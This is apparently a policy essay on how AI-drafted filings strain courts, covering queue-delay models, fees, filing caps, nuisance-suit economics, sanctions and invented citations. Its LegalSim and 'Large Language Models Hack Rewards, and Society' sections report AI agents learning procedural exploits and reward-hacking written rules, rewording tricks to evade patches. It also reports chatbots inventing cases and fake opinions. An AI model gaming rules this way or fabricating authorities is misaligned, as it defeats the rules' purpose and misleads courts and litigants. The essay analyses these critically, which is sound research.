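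The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate, and that the time each case needs varies at random, following an exponential distribution. It also assumes that one judge handles one case at a time, in order of arrival, and that nobody leaves the queue. The average applies only once the queue has had time to settle. In real courts, a federal judge has hundreds of cases open at once, and much of the time a lawsuit takes is spent waiting for the parties. A busy judge can also spend less time on each case. The model is useful for showing how suddenly delay can appear, but not for predicting how long a lawsuit will take.

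In the model, extra work per case slows the court as much as extra cases do. If every case takes 10 percent more work, the court's capacity falls from 100 cases a week to about 91. With 90 new cases arriving each week, each case then takes 1.1 weeks. The growth in docket entries is therefore at least as worrying as the growth in lawsuits, although a docket entry can be anything from a long motion to a one-line scheduling note.

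It is unclear how close federal courts are to this point. Shah and Levy put total civil filings in 2025 at 14.4 percent above the average before AI, which would take a court from 90 cases a week to 103. Cohen-Sasson, using different years and exclusions, found a rise of only 2.9 percent, which would take it to about 93. Cases are not yet taking longer, so courts either had spare capacity or are giving each case less attention. The lack of delay so far is only mildly reassuring, because in the model a queue that moves close to its limit takes several years to reach its new average, and Congress has not substantially increased the number of federal trial judges since 1990.

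State judges may have less spare capacity. At a Stanford conference in April, panelists said some face more than 100 cases in a morning, with three-quarters of litigants lacking a lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

### Fees and early screening

The federal filing fee of $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, has not prevented the surge. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose fee the court waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of the additional plaintiffs paid. A fee high enough to deter them would most burden people who earn slightly too much for a waiver, and would have little effect on a company pursuing a large claim.

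The fee also applies only to the lawsuit, not to the documents that follow, which create much of the new work. A court could instead allow each side a generous number of free motions and charge for any beyond that. This would affect ordinary litigants much less, but a rich party could still pay for unlimited motions, so the court would need a fixed limit as well.

Early screening is fairer because it depends on the claim, not the plaintiff's money. Judges can already dismiss a hopeless complaint before the defendant has to respond, and federal law requires this when the plaintiff has a fee waiver. This saves the defendant time but takes some of the court's, because someone has to read the complaint, and judges must read self-represented complaints generously. Before AI, a complaint full of relevant statutes suggested that someone with training had thought about the case, but the flagged complaints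 in Cohen-Sasson's sample cited more law and failed more often. Screeners now have to check whether the facts support the claim, which takes longer than judging how professional the complaint looks.

Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges or a special procedure, and possibly creating a new lower court that would handle the simplest ones mostly with AI. Unlike fees or caps, this would add capacity. But they count civil rights and job discrimination cases as simple, and a case can still be hard to decide even if it is easy to write up. Plaintiffs should at least be able to ask for an ordinary judge.

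### Caps on the number of filings

A court cannot stop accepting filings the way Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, stopped accepting stories in February 2023, when AI-written work pushed submissions to five times the usual number. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, instead limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. Its public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, whereas its programme committee said the two previous meetings had drawn about 800 each.

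The cap may have stopped a few people from submitting dozens of papers, but it could not reduce the total if many more people submitted one or two. A per-person limit on lawsuits would probably have the same problem. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4 percent of AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70.2 percent of unflagged ones, and a limit of five lawsuits per person would not affect these plaintiffs.

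A cap on filings would be more useful against organised filers. Georgetown Law points out that a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt collection suits, and that corporate filers in state courts are already using AI. They often win because the defendant never responds. Companies could easily evade a cap by forming more companies, so it would have to apply to all companies under common control. It would also delay the collection of valid debts. A better rule might require bulk filers to prove each debt before the court enters a default judgment, since the hundredth case would then take nearly as much work to prepare as the first.

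A cap on motions within each case would limit the growth in docket entries and apply equally to both sides. Judges would need the power to lift it, because a plaintiff may have to file many motions when a defendant hides evidence.

### Orders against individual litigants

When someone keeps filing baseless papers, a court can declare them a vexatious litigant and require permission, or a lawyer's signature, for further filings. On 18 November 2026 a Florida appeals court imposed a similar restriction on Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that Jones had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. The judges wrote that "abusive AI filing poses a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice" and ordered the clerk to reject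 his future filings unless a lawyer in good standing with the Florida Bar signs them.

Such an order is well targeted because it burdens only one person, but it came after about nineteen months. Seventy documents in that time is roughly four a month, which a determined person could have typed without AI. Someone making full use of AI could file seventy in an afternoon. Courts could respond faster if a sudden burst of filings automatically triggered a temporary pause and a prompt hearing.

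A lawyer's signature also does not reliably keep out bad filings. Two months earlier, another panel of Florida appeals judges had criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). Requiring a signature also means that a litigant who cannot afford a lawyer loses the right to be heard, even on a good point. Mistakes are therefore serious, and courts do make them. In December 2025, British Columbia's highest court overturned an order against a supposedly vexatious litigant because the judge had not followed a fair procedure (Khan, 2025, *B.C. court overturns ruling on vexatious litigant finding and special costs*).

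The same court took a milder approach in October 2026, in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*. One party, who represented himself, told the court he had prepared his submissions with AI. Justice Susan Griffin described judges as "a limited human resource" (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*) and wrote that they will not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. She had noticed more papers that were very long, aggressive in tone and impossible to understand, and suspected that AI had written at least some of them. Her ruling did not identify any specific AI error in the case.

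Shorter explanations reduce the work that each bad argument causes, without taking away anyone's right to file. They also remove some of the advantage of making fifty arguments instead of five. The harm is to litigants with one good argument among many bad ones, who may never learn whether the judge noticed it. A court could reduce this risk by asking these litigants to name their strongest points and answering those properly.

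### Triage with the court's own AI

Courts can use AI to sort cases. Texas already has a project on AI-assisted case categorisation, according to a National Center for State Courts report described by Michigan News Source. A system could group similar cases, spot duplicates, and show judges urgent ones first, such as an eviction due next week. In the queue model this increases μ, the rate at which the court handles cases, so a small improvement could greatly shorten delays in a court near its limit.

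Sorting errors matter less than rejection errors, because a wrongly sorted case still reaches a judge. Existing systems are not accurate enough to reject filings on their own. Spotting unreliable citations is a fairly mechanical task, yet in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5, now an old model, caught 84.4 percent of them but raised many false alarms. Newer models should do better, but a court would still need to test its system on its own cases. Judges could read a random sample of the filings the system ranked lowest and publish how often it was wrong, with separate figures for self-represented litigants.

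Courts could also run a free AI service that asks people what happened before they file, tells them if they have chosen the wrong court or missed a deadline, and explains the alternatives to suing. This would prevent some hopeless cases without forbidding any. The same service could help defendants, many of whom lose eviction and debt cases because they never appear. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* quotes David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, who sees "massive access-widening potential" in AI that translates legal language and matches problems to solutions. If the service works, courts will have more contested cases to hear, because defendants who would have lost by default will appear and argue.

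## Lawful tactics that impose cost and delay

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can make the other spend money. Suppose the seller in the data dispute knows that it took $90,000 and delivered nothing. It can still demand three years of the start-up's emails, file a new motion every week, and then offer $20,000 to end the case. The start-up is then better off accepting if continuing the case would cost it more than $70,000. This is a procedural exploit, a series of moves that each obey the rules but together defeat the rules' purpose. Lawyers have long used such exploits, and AI has made each move cheaper.

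### Discovery, motions, courts and stays

A discovery request takes minutes to write and can take months to answer. *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two ways to abuse discovery. The requesting side can ask for far more than it needs, and the answering side can bury the useful documents among useless ones. The paper puts discovery at one-third to one-half of the cost of cases that use it. It also cites a defence lawyers' association's estimate that parties produce more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. The association has an interest in making discovery look wasteful, and a page can be useful without reaching a trial.

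Serial motions work similarly, because a party that doesn't answer a motion risks losing the point. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Minh Vu, who defends companies against disability claims, said that self-represented opponents using AI had replied to her filings within an hour. An employment lawyer estimated that defending against such opponents costs 10 to 15 percent more. These are defence lawyers' impressions, and many of the litigants may have believed what a chatbot told them about their case.

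Plaintiffs can also choose a favourable court. In 2015, patent plaintiffs filed more than 40 percent of American patent suits in one federal district in eastern Texas. The Supreme Court made choosing a court in this way much harder in 2017.

In the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses, or stays, most lawsuits against the debtor. In a manoeuvre known as the Texas two-step, a company splits in two under Texas law, assigns its legal liabilities to one of the new companies and puts that company into bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson did this in 2021, which paused about 38,000 lawsuits over its talcum powder. An appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in 2023 because the new company was not in financial distress, but by then the claimants had waited more than a year.

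### Why defendants pay to end weak claims

Rosenberg and Shavell's *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (1985) explains why a rational defendant may pay someone who has almost no case. In its example, the plaintiff has a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs $25 and a trial would cost another $100, so the plaintiff would never go to trial for an expected $10. The defendant knows this, but if it ignores the suit it loses $1,000 by default, and if it defends itself it spends $200 before the plaintiff gives up. It therefore does better to pay a demand for $180. In this model, a plaintiff with a hopeless case profits whenever filing costs less than the defendant would spend on its defence and less than the amount claimed.

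If AI cut the plaintiff's trial costs from $100 to $5, an expected $10 would be worth pursuing. The defendant would then face $200 in defence costs plus an expected loss of $10, so it should pay up to $210 to settle. The extra $10 is trivial, but the defendant could no longer end the case by fighting back, because the plaintiff would no longer give up.

AI can also reduce the defendant's costs. If the plaintiff's costs stay the same and the defence costs $20 instead of $200, the plaintiff can extract at most $20, which is less than the cost of filing. The nuisance value of a suit therefore depends on the gap between the two sides' costs. That gap may well grow when a plaintiff files whatever the software produces, because the defendant's lawyers still have to read it and check the citations.

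A defendant that expects many such suits can also fight one that would be cheaper to settle, to gain a reputation for toughness. Mohamed and Curran (2026), in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, similarly warn companies that automatically paying weak claims encourages repeat and copycat filings, though they also advise settling good claims efficiently.

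The same leverage helps honest people with small claims. Rosenberg and Shavell's second plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning $300 but would have to spend $250 at trial, and so would lose money on average by going to trial. This plaintiff can still get a settlement of up to $200, because the defendant would rather pay than defend. Easier drafting makes more such claims worth bringing. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) presents a formal model in which someone suing alone should proceed only if the claim is worth more than the cost of drafting divided by the chance of success. In a hypothetical case with a 20 percent chance of success and $1,000 worth of drafting effort, that threshold is $5,000. If AI removes 95 percent of the effort, the threshold falls to $250. Any remedy aimed at the first plaintiff is likely to hinder the second as well.

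### Patent suits that cost less to settle than to defend

The best-documented human practice of this kind involves patents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016) compelled 22 patent assertion entities, firms that acquire patents to license them or sue over them, to hand over private records. The group it called litigation entities filed 96 percent of the lawsuits in the study but earned about 20 percent of the revenue. Their typical licence brought in less than the low end of what a defendant would spend on the early stages of a case, which the FTC considered consistent with nuisance litigation. IPWatchdog's *Why should litigation costs of the infringer be relevant* (2016) reports that 77 percent of the group's settlements were below $300,000, while a defence through the end of discovery cost between $300,000 and $2.5 million.

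The Technology Policy Institute objects that these may have been valid claims that were not worth much. The objection is fair, since the FTC's figures do not show who had infringed a patent. A company facing a $300,000 defence would pay $200,000 to end a good claim or a bad one, so the size of a settlement does not show whether the claim was good. The firms needed real patents and willing lawyers, which limited how many suits they could bring. Cheap drafting lets people with neither use the same method in areas such as consumer law where an individual can sue without a lawyer.

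### The penalty needed to deter a $50 motion

Suppose a motion would pressure the other side into paying $3,000 more to settle. If drafting it costs $5,000, the motion loses $2,000, and nobody acting for money files it. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $50, the motion gains $2,950. If the court sanctions such motions 5 percent of the time, the motion stops paying on average only when the penalty exceeds

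$2,950 ÷ 0.05 = $59,000.

This assumes that the filer keeps the settlement, cares only about the average result and has $59,000 to lose. Few courts would impose that much for one motion. Strom reports that, as of March 2026, the largest sanction in a database of AI misuse in court was just over $66,000, for a whole campaign of duplicate motions and fake citations. The defendants had asked for more than $210,000. The plaintiff has appealed and filed a 456-page opening brief.

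Courts would do better to catch more of these motions or make them less expensive to answer. If courts caught half of them, a penalty of just over $5,900 would be enough to deter the filer. If the opponent could use AI to answer the motion for $100, it would pay no more than $100 to avoid answering. The filer would then gain at most $50, and a penalty of just over $1,000 would deter it at a 5 percent risk of being caught.

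Catching more of these tactics is difficult because each move, by itself, obeys the rules. Federal Rule 11 forbids filing papers to harass or delay, but a judge has to infer the purpose. Rosenberg and Shavell noted in 1985 that courts had been reluctant to punish weak suits under the rule, because a plaintiff can almost always find an arguably reasonable basis for one. A judge who looks at the whole series of motions is more likely to see the purpose than one who rules on each motion separately.

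### LegalSim

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a lawsuit to test whether AI agents would discover procedural exploits. A plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing from 13 types of action, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions, changing venue or offering to settle. The program tracks each side's budget, fees, accumulated burden, sanctions and strength of case. Procedural "gates" temporarily block some actions. A bankruptcy filing, for example, stops motions and discovery for sixty steps. The judge is modeled as a set of probabilities, with a grant rate of 65 percent and a sanction tendency of 0.25 for the permissive judge, and 35 percent and 0.70 for the strict one.

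Four policies for choosing moves played against each other. The first followed hand-written rules. The second used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, to choose each move. The third, a "contextual bandit", learned which broad tactic to use, such as delay, and GPT-4o then chose the specific move. The fourth learned from rewards by trial and error, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.

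Badhe measures exploitation with a weighted score:

- 35 percent is the opponent's fees divided by one's own.
- 25 percent is the opponent's burden divided by one plus one's own.
- 25 percent reflects settlement offers made with a weak case.
- 15 percent reflects staying clear of sanctions.

The win rates below count a settlement as half a win, and the rating comes from a league in which every policy played every other policy.

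| Policy | Win rate | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant | League rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.2% | 1.3 | 0.8 | −97.6 |
| Contextual bandit | 57.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 15.8 | 5.5 | 95.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 25.4% | 40.0 | 8.3 | −97.9 |

The results only weakly support Badhe's conclusion that the agents discovered exploits nobody had programmed. The hand-written policy, which learned nothing, had by far the highest exploit score and won least often, so heavy procedural pressure was not associated with winning in this simulator. PPO won most often but came almost last in the league. It had trained for 300 games against the hand-written policy, the only league opponent it had an advantage over.

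The experimental setup also encouraged the agents to use these tactics. PPO's reward added 0.20 for each unit of burden it put on the opponent and subtracted only 0.01 for each unit of its own cost, so it is unsurprising that it learned to impose burdens. GPT-4o's prompt included filing for bankruptcy to cause delay among its examples of good moves. The paper's sample exploit is three document requests with a settlement offer between them, a tactic litigators would recognise.

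Badhe flags a game as exploitative at an exploit score of 0.6, but a party whose fees and burden only equal its opponent's can score almost that much. The score also divides by a party's own fees, so it can become very large when the party spends very little, even if the opponent's bill is modest.

The average exploit score in Badhe's paper was 24.6 at the lowest sanction setting and 25.7 at the highest, contrary to the paper's claim that stricter sanctions reliably lowered scores. These results do not show that sanctions fail to deter, however, because avoiding sanctions makes up only a small part of the score and two of the four policies could not learn from the harsher penalties.

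A simulation like this can show that a set of written rules permits a costly sequence of moves, and it can compare two versions of a rule under the same assumptions. It cannot show how often real litigants would use the sequence or how much it would cost. Real judges remember earlier motions and lose patience with repeated ones, and Badhe acknowledges that nobody has checked the findings against real cases. GPT-4o is also so far behind current models that its results are weak evidence of what they would do. The published results omit the most useful figure, how often the side with the stronger case won, although the program could calculate it.

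### Agents that search rules for loopholes

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Coming AI Hackers* that anyone can hack a system of rules by following the rules in a way that subverts their intent, as in tax avoidance. He expects AI to find such hacks much faster than people can repair the laws. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he thought the ambiguity of most human rules would be a defence in the near term, because an AI system needed formal rules, a clear goal and feedback to search for hacks. Language models have weakened that defence because they can work directly from ordinary legal text.

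In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale, building 72 simulated settings governed by written rules. In 32 of them, they took a real regulation, removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes, and trained a language model to score well under the remaining rules without telling it to look for loopholes. The model's strategies matched 61 percent of the removed amendments, and 91 percent of its strategies corresponded to a real amendment.

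One setting involved litigation directly. Under American drug law, a company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can automatically delay the competitor's approval for 30 months, whether or not the suit has merit. Companies used to obtain several of these delays in a row, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. The model found this loophole first and later found others that Congress has debated but not closed.

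The model had probably read about many of these loopholes before the experiment, so the results partly reflect memory. Training also mattered less than the headline suggests. The same model without the extra training, sampled many times, matched 54 percent of the real amendments. In settings with invented rules and fictional worlds, it outperformed the trained version, 61 percent to 52 percent. This is a concern for courts because a litigant could find many loopholes by asking an ordinary model repeatedly.

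Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in their settings by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Closing loopholes one at a time did not work well either. In longer runs, the model often reworded the same underlying trick to comply with the latest patch. Their simulator is crude, as they acknowledge, but the result fits the problem with sanctions, which is that a heavier penalty on known abuses makes unpenalised moves more attractive.

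Finding a loophole is easier than knowing whether it works. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 real tax-avoidance schemes. The models were mostly mediocre, though one from OpenAI invented what seems to be a new scheme that works. When the researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it would certainly fail, OpenAI's o3 still considered 12 of the 36 potentially viable. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes. In litigation, though, such a mistake may do the attacker little harm, since the opponent has to answer even a motion that is only arguable.

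### Limits on discovery and judge-set timetables

The proportionality rule is the most direct limit on discovery abuse. But Curl and colleagues point out that if AI makes each document cheaper to review, judges may find larger requests proportional, and the total bill may stay high. Fixed limits would work better because they wouldn't rise as review gets cheaper. Federal rules already limit each side to 25 written questions and ten depositions by default, but they don't cap the number of document requests.

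A numerical cap on requests mostly hurts the side without the documents, even though it applies equally to both. A worker who sues over discrimination may need the company's pay records and emails, while the company needs little from the worker. Badhe's proposal to shift costs according to the ratio of the two sides' burdens would hurt such plaintiffs even more, because the ratio would be high in almost any honest suit by an individual against a large company. A fairer rule would give each side a core set of documents without any request and require it to justify requests for more.

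Judges can also set a timetable. This limits delay but does less to limit the number of filings, since an AI system can have twenty motions ready by any deadline. Tight deadlines are also hardest on honest people with little money, who may have jobs and children and no good AI system. Before shortening the time to respond to filings, a judge should therefore limit what a party may file. The judge should also forgive a first missed deadline by someone without a lawyer.

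### Fee shifting and security for costs

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyer, while under the English rule the loser pays most of the winner's costs. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, nuisance suits disappear under the English rule because the defendant can fight and recover its defense costs. They caution that they are not recommending the rule, since it also changes which other suits people bring.

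AI worsens the English rule's side effect of deterring people with good claims. Suppose a plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning, spends $50 on the case with AI's help, and faces a company that will spend $20,000 on lawyers. Under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, the suit is worth bringing for anything above about $71. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, the plaintiff has a 30 percent chance of owing $20,050, so the suit is worth bringing only above about $8,600. Most people would want much more than that before risking their savings. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) adds that when AI legal advice fails, the loss falls on individual users, often those least able to understand the risk, and proposes insurance as the answer.

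Fee shifting also fails against a party with nothing to lose, as Mohamed and Curran acknowledge, though they think an order may still have some deterrent value. The most sensible version would shift only the cost of a particular abusive motion or request, and cap the amount for individuals. Honest plaintiffs would then not risk having to pay the other side's fees for losing their main claim.

Security for costs requires a plaintiff to deposit money or provide a guarantee before the case continues, so that the defendant can recover its costs if it wins. It would work well against companies with almost no assets that an AI system could use to sue. But the start-up in the data dispute might also have almost no assets, because the seller took its $90,000. English courts can order security from a company that seems unable to pay, but not from an individual merely because they are poor. Courts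 can also consider whether the defendant caused the plaintiff's lack of money and whether the order would stifle a genuine claim.

Rosenberg and Shavell (2004), in *A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits*, suggest letting a defendant ask the court to bar any settlement. A plaintiff who was bluffing would then have to withdraw and, knowing this, would not sue. This works only if a trial would cost the plaintiff more than they expect to win. If AI cuts the cost of a trial to $5, a plaintiff with an expected recovery of $10 would still go to trial. The option would still deter people who have to pay a lawyer, including an honest plaintiff with a 70 percent chance of winning $300.

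### Testing procedural rules with AI before adoption

Liu and colleagues propose using the same search for defence. Before a rule takes effect, its drafters could ask AI agents to exploit it, then fix any loopholes they find. Schneier expects AI to favour defenders in the long run because they can fix rules before putting them into use, though old rules will stay vulnerable in the meantime. Testing rules in advance suits court procedure fairly well. Amending a federal procedural rule usually takes two or three years, which leaves time for testing and also makes it worthwhile, since mistakes are slow to correct.

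A committee considering a new limit on document requests could give the draft to several current models and have them play both sides of cases whose correct outcome it has decided in advance. It would record what each side spent, how long each case took and whether the right side won. Experienced litigators would then check whether any exploits the models found could happen in a real court. Liu and colleagues also insist on human experts for this step, and describe the models' output as hypotheses.

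Such a test could still harm people with little money if the committee looked only for abuse. Every patch adds a condition or a form, and litigants without lawyers are the most likely to get it wrong. The committee should include a simulated party with a good claim, $200 and no legal training, and reject any patch that makes this party lose much more often. It would also need to keep unpatched exploits confidential, since a published list would help anyone planning to use them.

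## Making a named person answer for filings and statements

Caps and cost rules limit how much a party files but do little to ensure that it is true. To keep filings and statements truthful, courts rely mainly on human verification, in which a named person checks a filing or statement, vouches for it, and risks a fine, the loss of a licence or prison if it is false. The court then does not have to check everything itself.

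The US Supreme Court's decision in *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) shows why whoever signs a court filing should answer for it. A trade directory publisher said it had planted false information in ten entries, and accused a rival of copying them. The trial judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained nothing false. The publisher could have made those calls before it sued. The Supreme Court upheld a sanction of nearly $14,000 against it, and held that a client who signs a court paper must make a reasonable inquiry before signing, just as a lawyer must.

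### What the signer promises

That duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, at least one lawyer must sign every pleading and motion in their own name, or the party must sign personally if they have no lawyer. The signer vouches, after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper has no improper purpose such as delay, that its legal arguments are not frivolous, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after discovery. Under the 1991 version, the signer also vouched that they had read the paper. The current version does not say this, but a reasonable inquiry would seem to require reading it.

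An opponent who wants sanctions must send the sanctions motion to the signer and wait 21 days before filing it. During that time the signer can withdraw the challenged paper without penalty. The appeals judge Britt Grant wrote in 2022 that this rewards litigants who admit their mistakes. The rule treats honest errors sensibly, but it also lets someone file twenty doubtful AI-written motions and withdraw only the ones an opponent challenges. Judges who act on their own initiative do not have to wait the 21 days.

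Lawyers also owe courts a duty of candour, and a serious breach can end a career. Under the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law, must correct one already made, and must disclose binding precedent against the client that the other side has missed. The duty mainly covers what a lawyer knows to be false, while Rule 11 also covers carelessness.

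Witnesses swear or affirm that they will tell the truth. Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison, but only for someone who deliberately says something important that they do not believe. A true but misleading answer is not perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the head of a bankrupt film company whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that the company had had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have pressed him for a direct answer. AI could help a witness write a whole statement this way, and a written statement gives the other side no chance to ask follow-up questions as it is made.

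### Invented citations

The best evidence on how well signature requirements work against AI comes from filings that cite legal precedents invented by chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer signed a brief that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT. ChatGPT made up at least six cases, and the signer read none of them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

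Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started that database in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, so it omits inventions that nobody noticed. In October, Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 American entries. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885, or 59 percent, and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

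The worldwide quarterly number of these cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as more rulings reach the database. But AI-assisted filings have probably become more common this year, so the share of them containing an invented case may be falling faster than the count.

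Some of the errors may also have become harder to notice. In February, Elrod (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem is now often false quotations attributed to real cases. A judge can discover in seconds that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find that a quotation is missing from it.

Human lawyers make many citation errors too. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of millions of filings from 2015 to 2025, which found that roughly 6 percent of citations were defective in every year, with no spike after chatbots arrived. Either invented citations are still rare compared with ordinary mistakes, or the study's method cannot distinguish the two. Invented citations still matter because they cannot lead the reader to the right case,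 as a citation with a typing error often does.

How often an unchecked brief contains an invention depends on the model and on the number of citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT. About 25 percent of the early versions' citations were false, compared with 1.23 percent for the best version from 2024 and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. If errors are independent and each citation is false with probability p, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is

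1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

This is 22 percent at the lowest rate and 74 percent at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models should do better, especially when they can search a legal database. But even at the lowest rate, a lawyer who never checks citations will soon cite an invented case in a filing.

The opposing party often checks a filing for errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed that a government lawyer's filing contained fabricated quotations, and the court confirmed it. This safeguard is missing when the defendant never appears or when neither side can afford to check.

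### Errors in judges' own rulings

In July 2025, two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations or other serious errors. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. They said both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. In a Georgia divorce case the same year, a trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer. An appeals court threw out the order because it relied on cases that do not exist, and fined the lawyer $2,500.

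Rule 11 does not apply to judges. A party can appeal or ask for a correction, but that takes money and someone who reads the ruling closely. The errors in Neals's and Wingate's rulings became known because lawyers in the cases complained.

### Larger sanctions, small typical fines

Some of the penalties are now much larger than the one in *Mata*. The largest penalty Vaquill lists for a lawyer is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up. In June 2026 another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In September a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective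 Character'*.

The typical penalty is still modest. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a sum above $1, and the median is $3,000. If checking the 20 citations in a brief takes three hours, that time is worth $876 at the average hourly rate of $292 that Arbel reported. A lawyer facing a $3,000 fine would save money by checking only if the chance of having to pay it were above 29 percent. Lawyers probably fear losing their licence or their clients more than the fine, but Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries.

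Nobody has good data on whether any of this works as a deterrent. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check their citations. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that penalties have been too uneven to stop the trend, and that Congress should require federal courts to report them. The recent fall in cases weakens its claim about penalties a little, but better software could explain the fall just as well as fear of sanctions could.

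### Disclosure, certificates and automatic checks

In 2023 some American judges began ordering lawyers to disclose any use of AI. A disclosure warns inexperienced litigants and helps the judge decide where to look, but it does not show whether the filing is accurate. Once most lawyers use AI, nearly every filing will include a disclosure. Courts cannot reliably detect AI text in a single filing, so dishonest litigants can leave the disclosure out.

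The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which decided *Fletcher*, considered a rule requiring litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the proposal after several commenters argued that existing rules already require accuracy. *Fletcher* later tested whether those rules were enough. In an appeal against sanctions for failing to investigate a claim, the lawyer Heather Hersh filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges sent her written questions, searched the databases she named, and found none of the quotations there. They fined her $2,500, and would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been honest.

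The existing rules were enough to punish Hersh. A certificate might not have stopped her, since she had already signed the brief, but with one the court could have shown more easily that she had said something false.

A better certificate covers a filing's accuracy, whoever or whatever wrote the text. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one state's new requirement to verify in filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Sobel, Liu and Park argue that courts should not treat citation errors differently because AI made them. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says in R Street's *Due Processing* that lawyers were "hallucinating well before AI". But the certificate could become one more line that nobody reads. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering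 what the signature means. A court could make the certificate more concrete by requiring a link to the exact passage that supports each point, which would also help the opponent check it.

Software can do part of the checking. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool that checks citations against a public database of more than 18 million. It shows whether a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point. An AI agent can attempt this second check. In Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an agent using GPT-5 caught every nonexistent case, 82.6 percent of altered quotations and 84 percent of misrepresented holdings.

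However, fewer than half of the agent's warnings were correct, and about a quarter of the citations in that test were false. If only 6 percent of citations were false and the agent raised false alarms at the same rate, about one warning in seven would be correct. Courts should therefore use such a tool only to decide what a person reads next.

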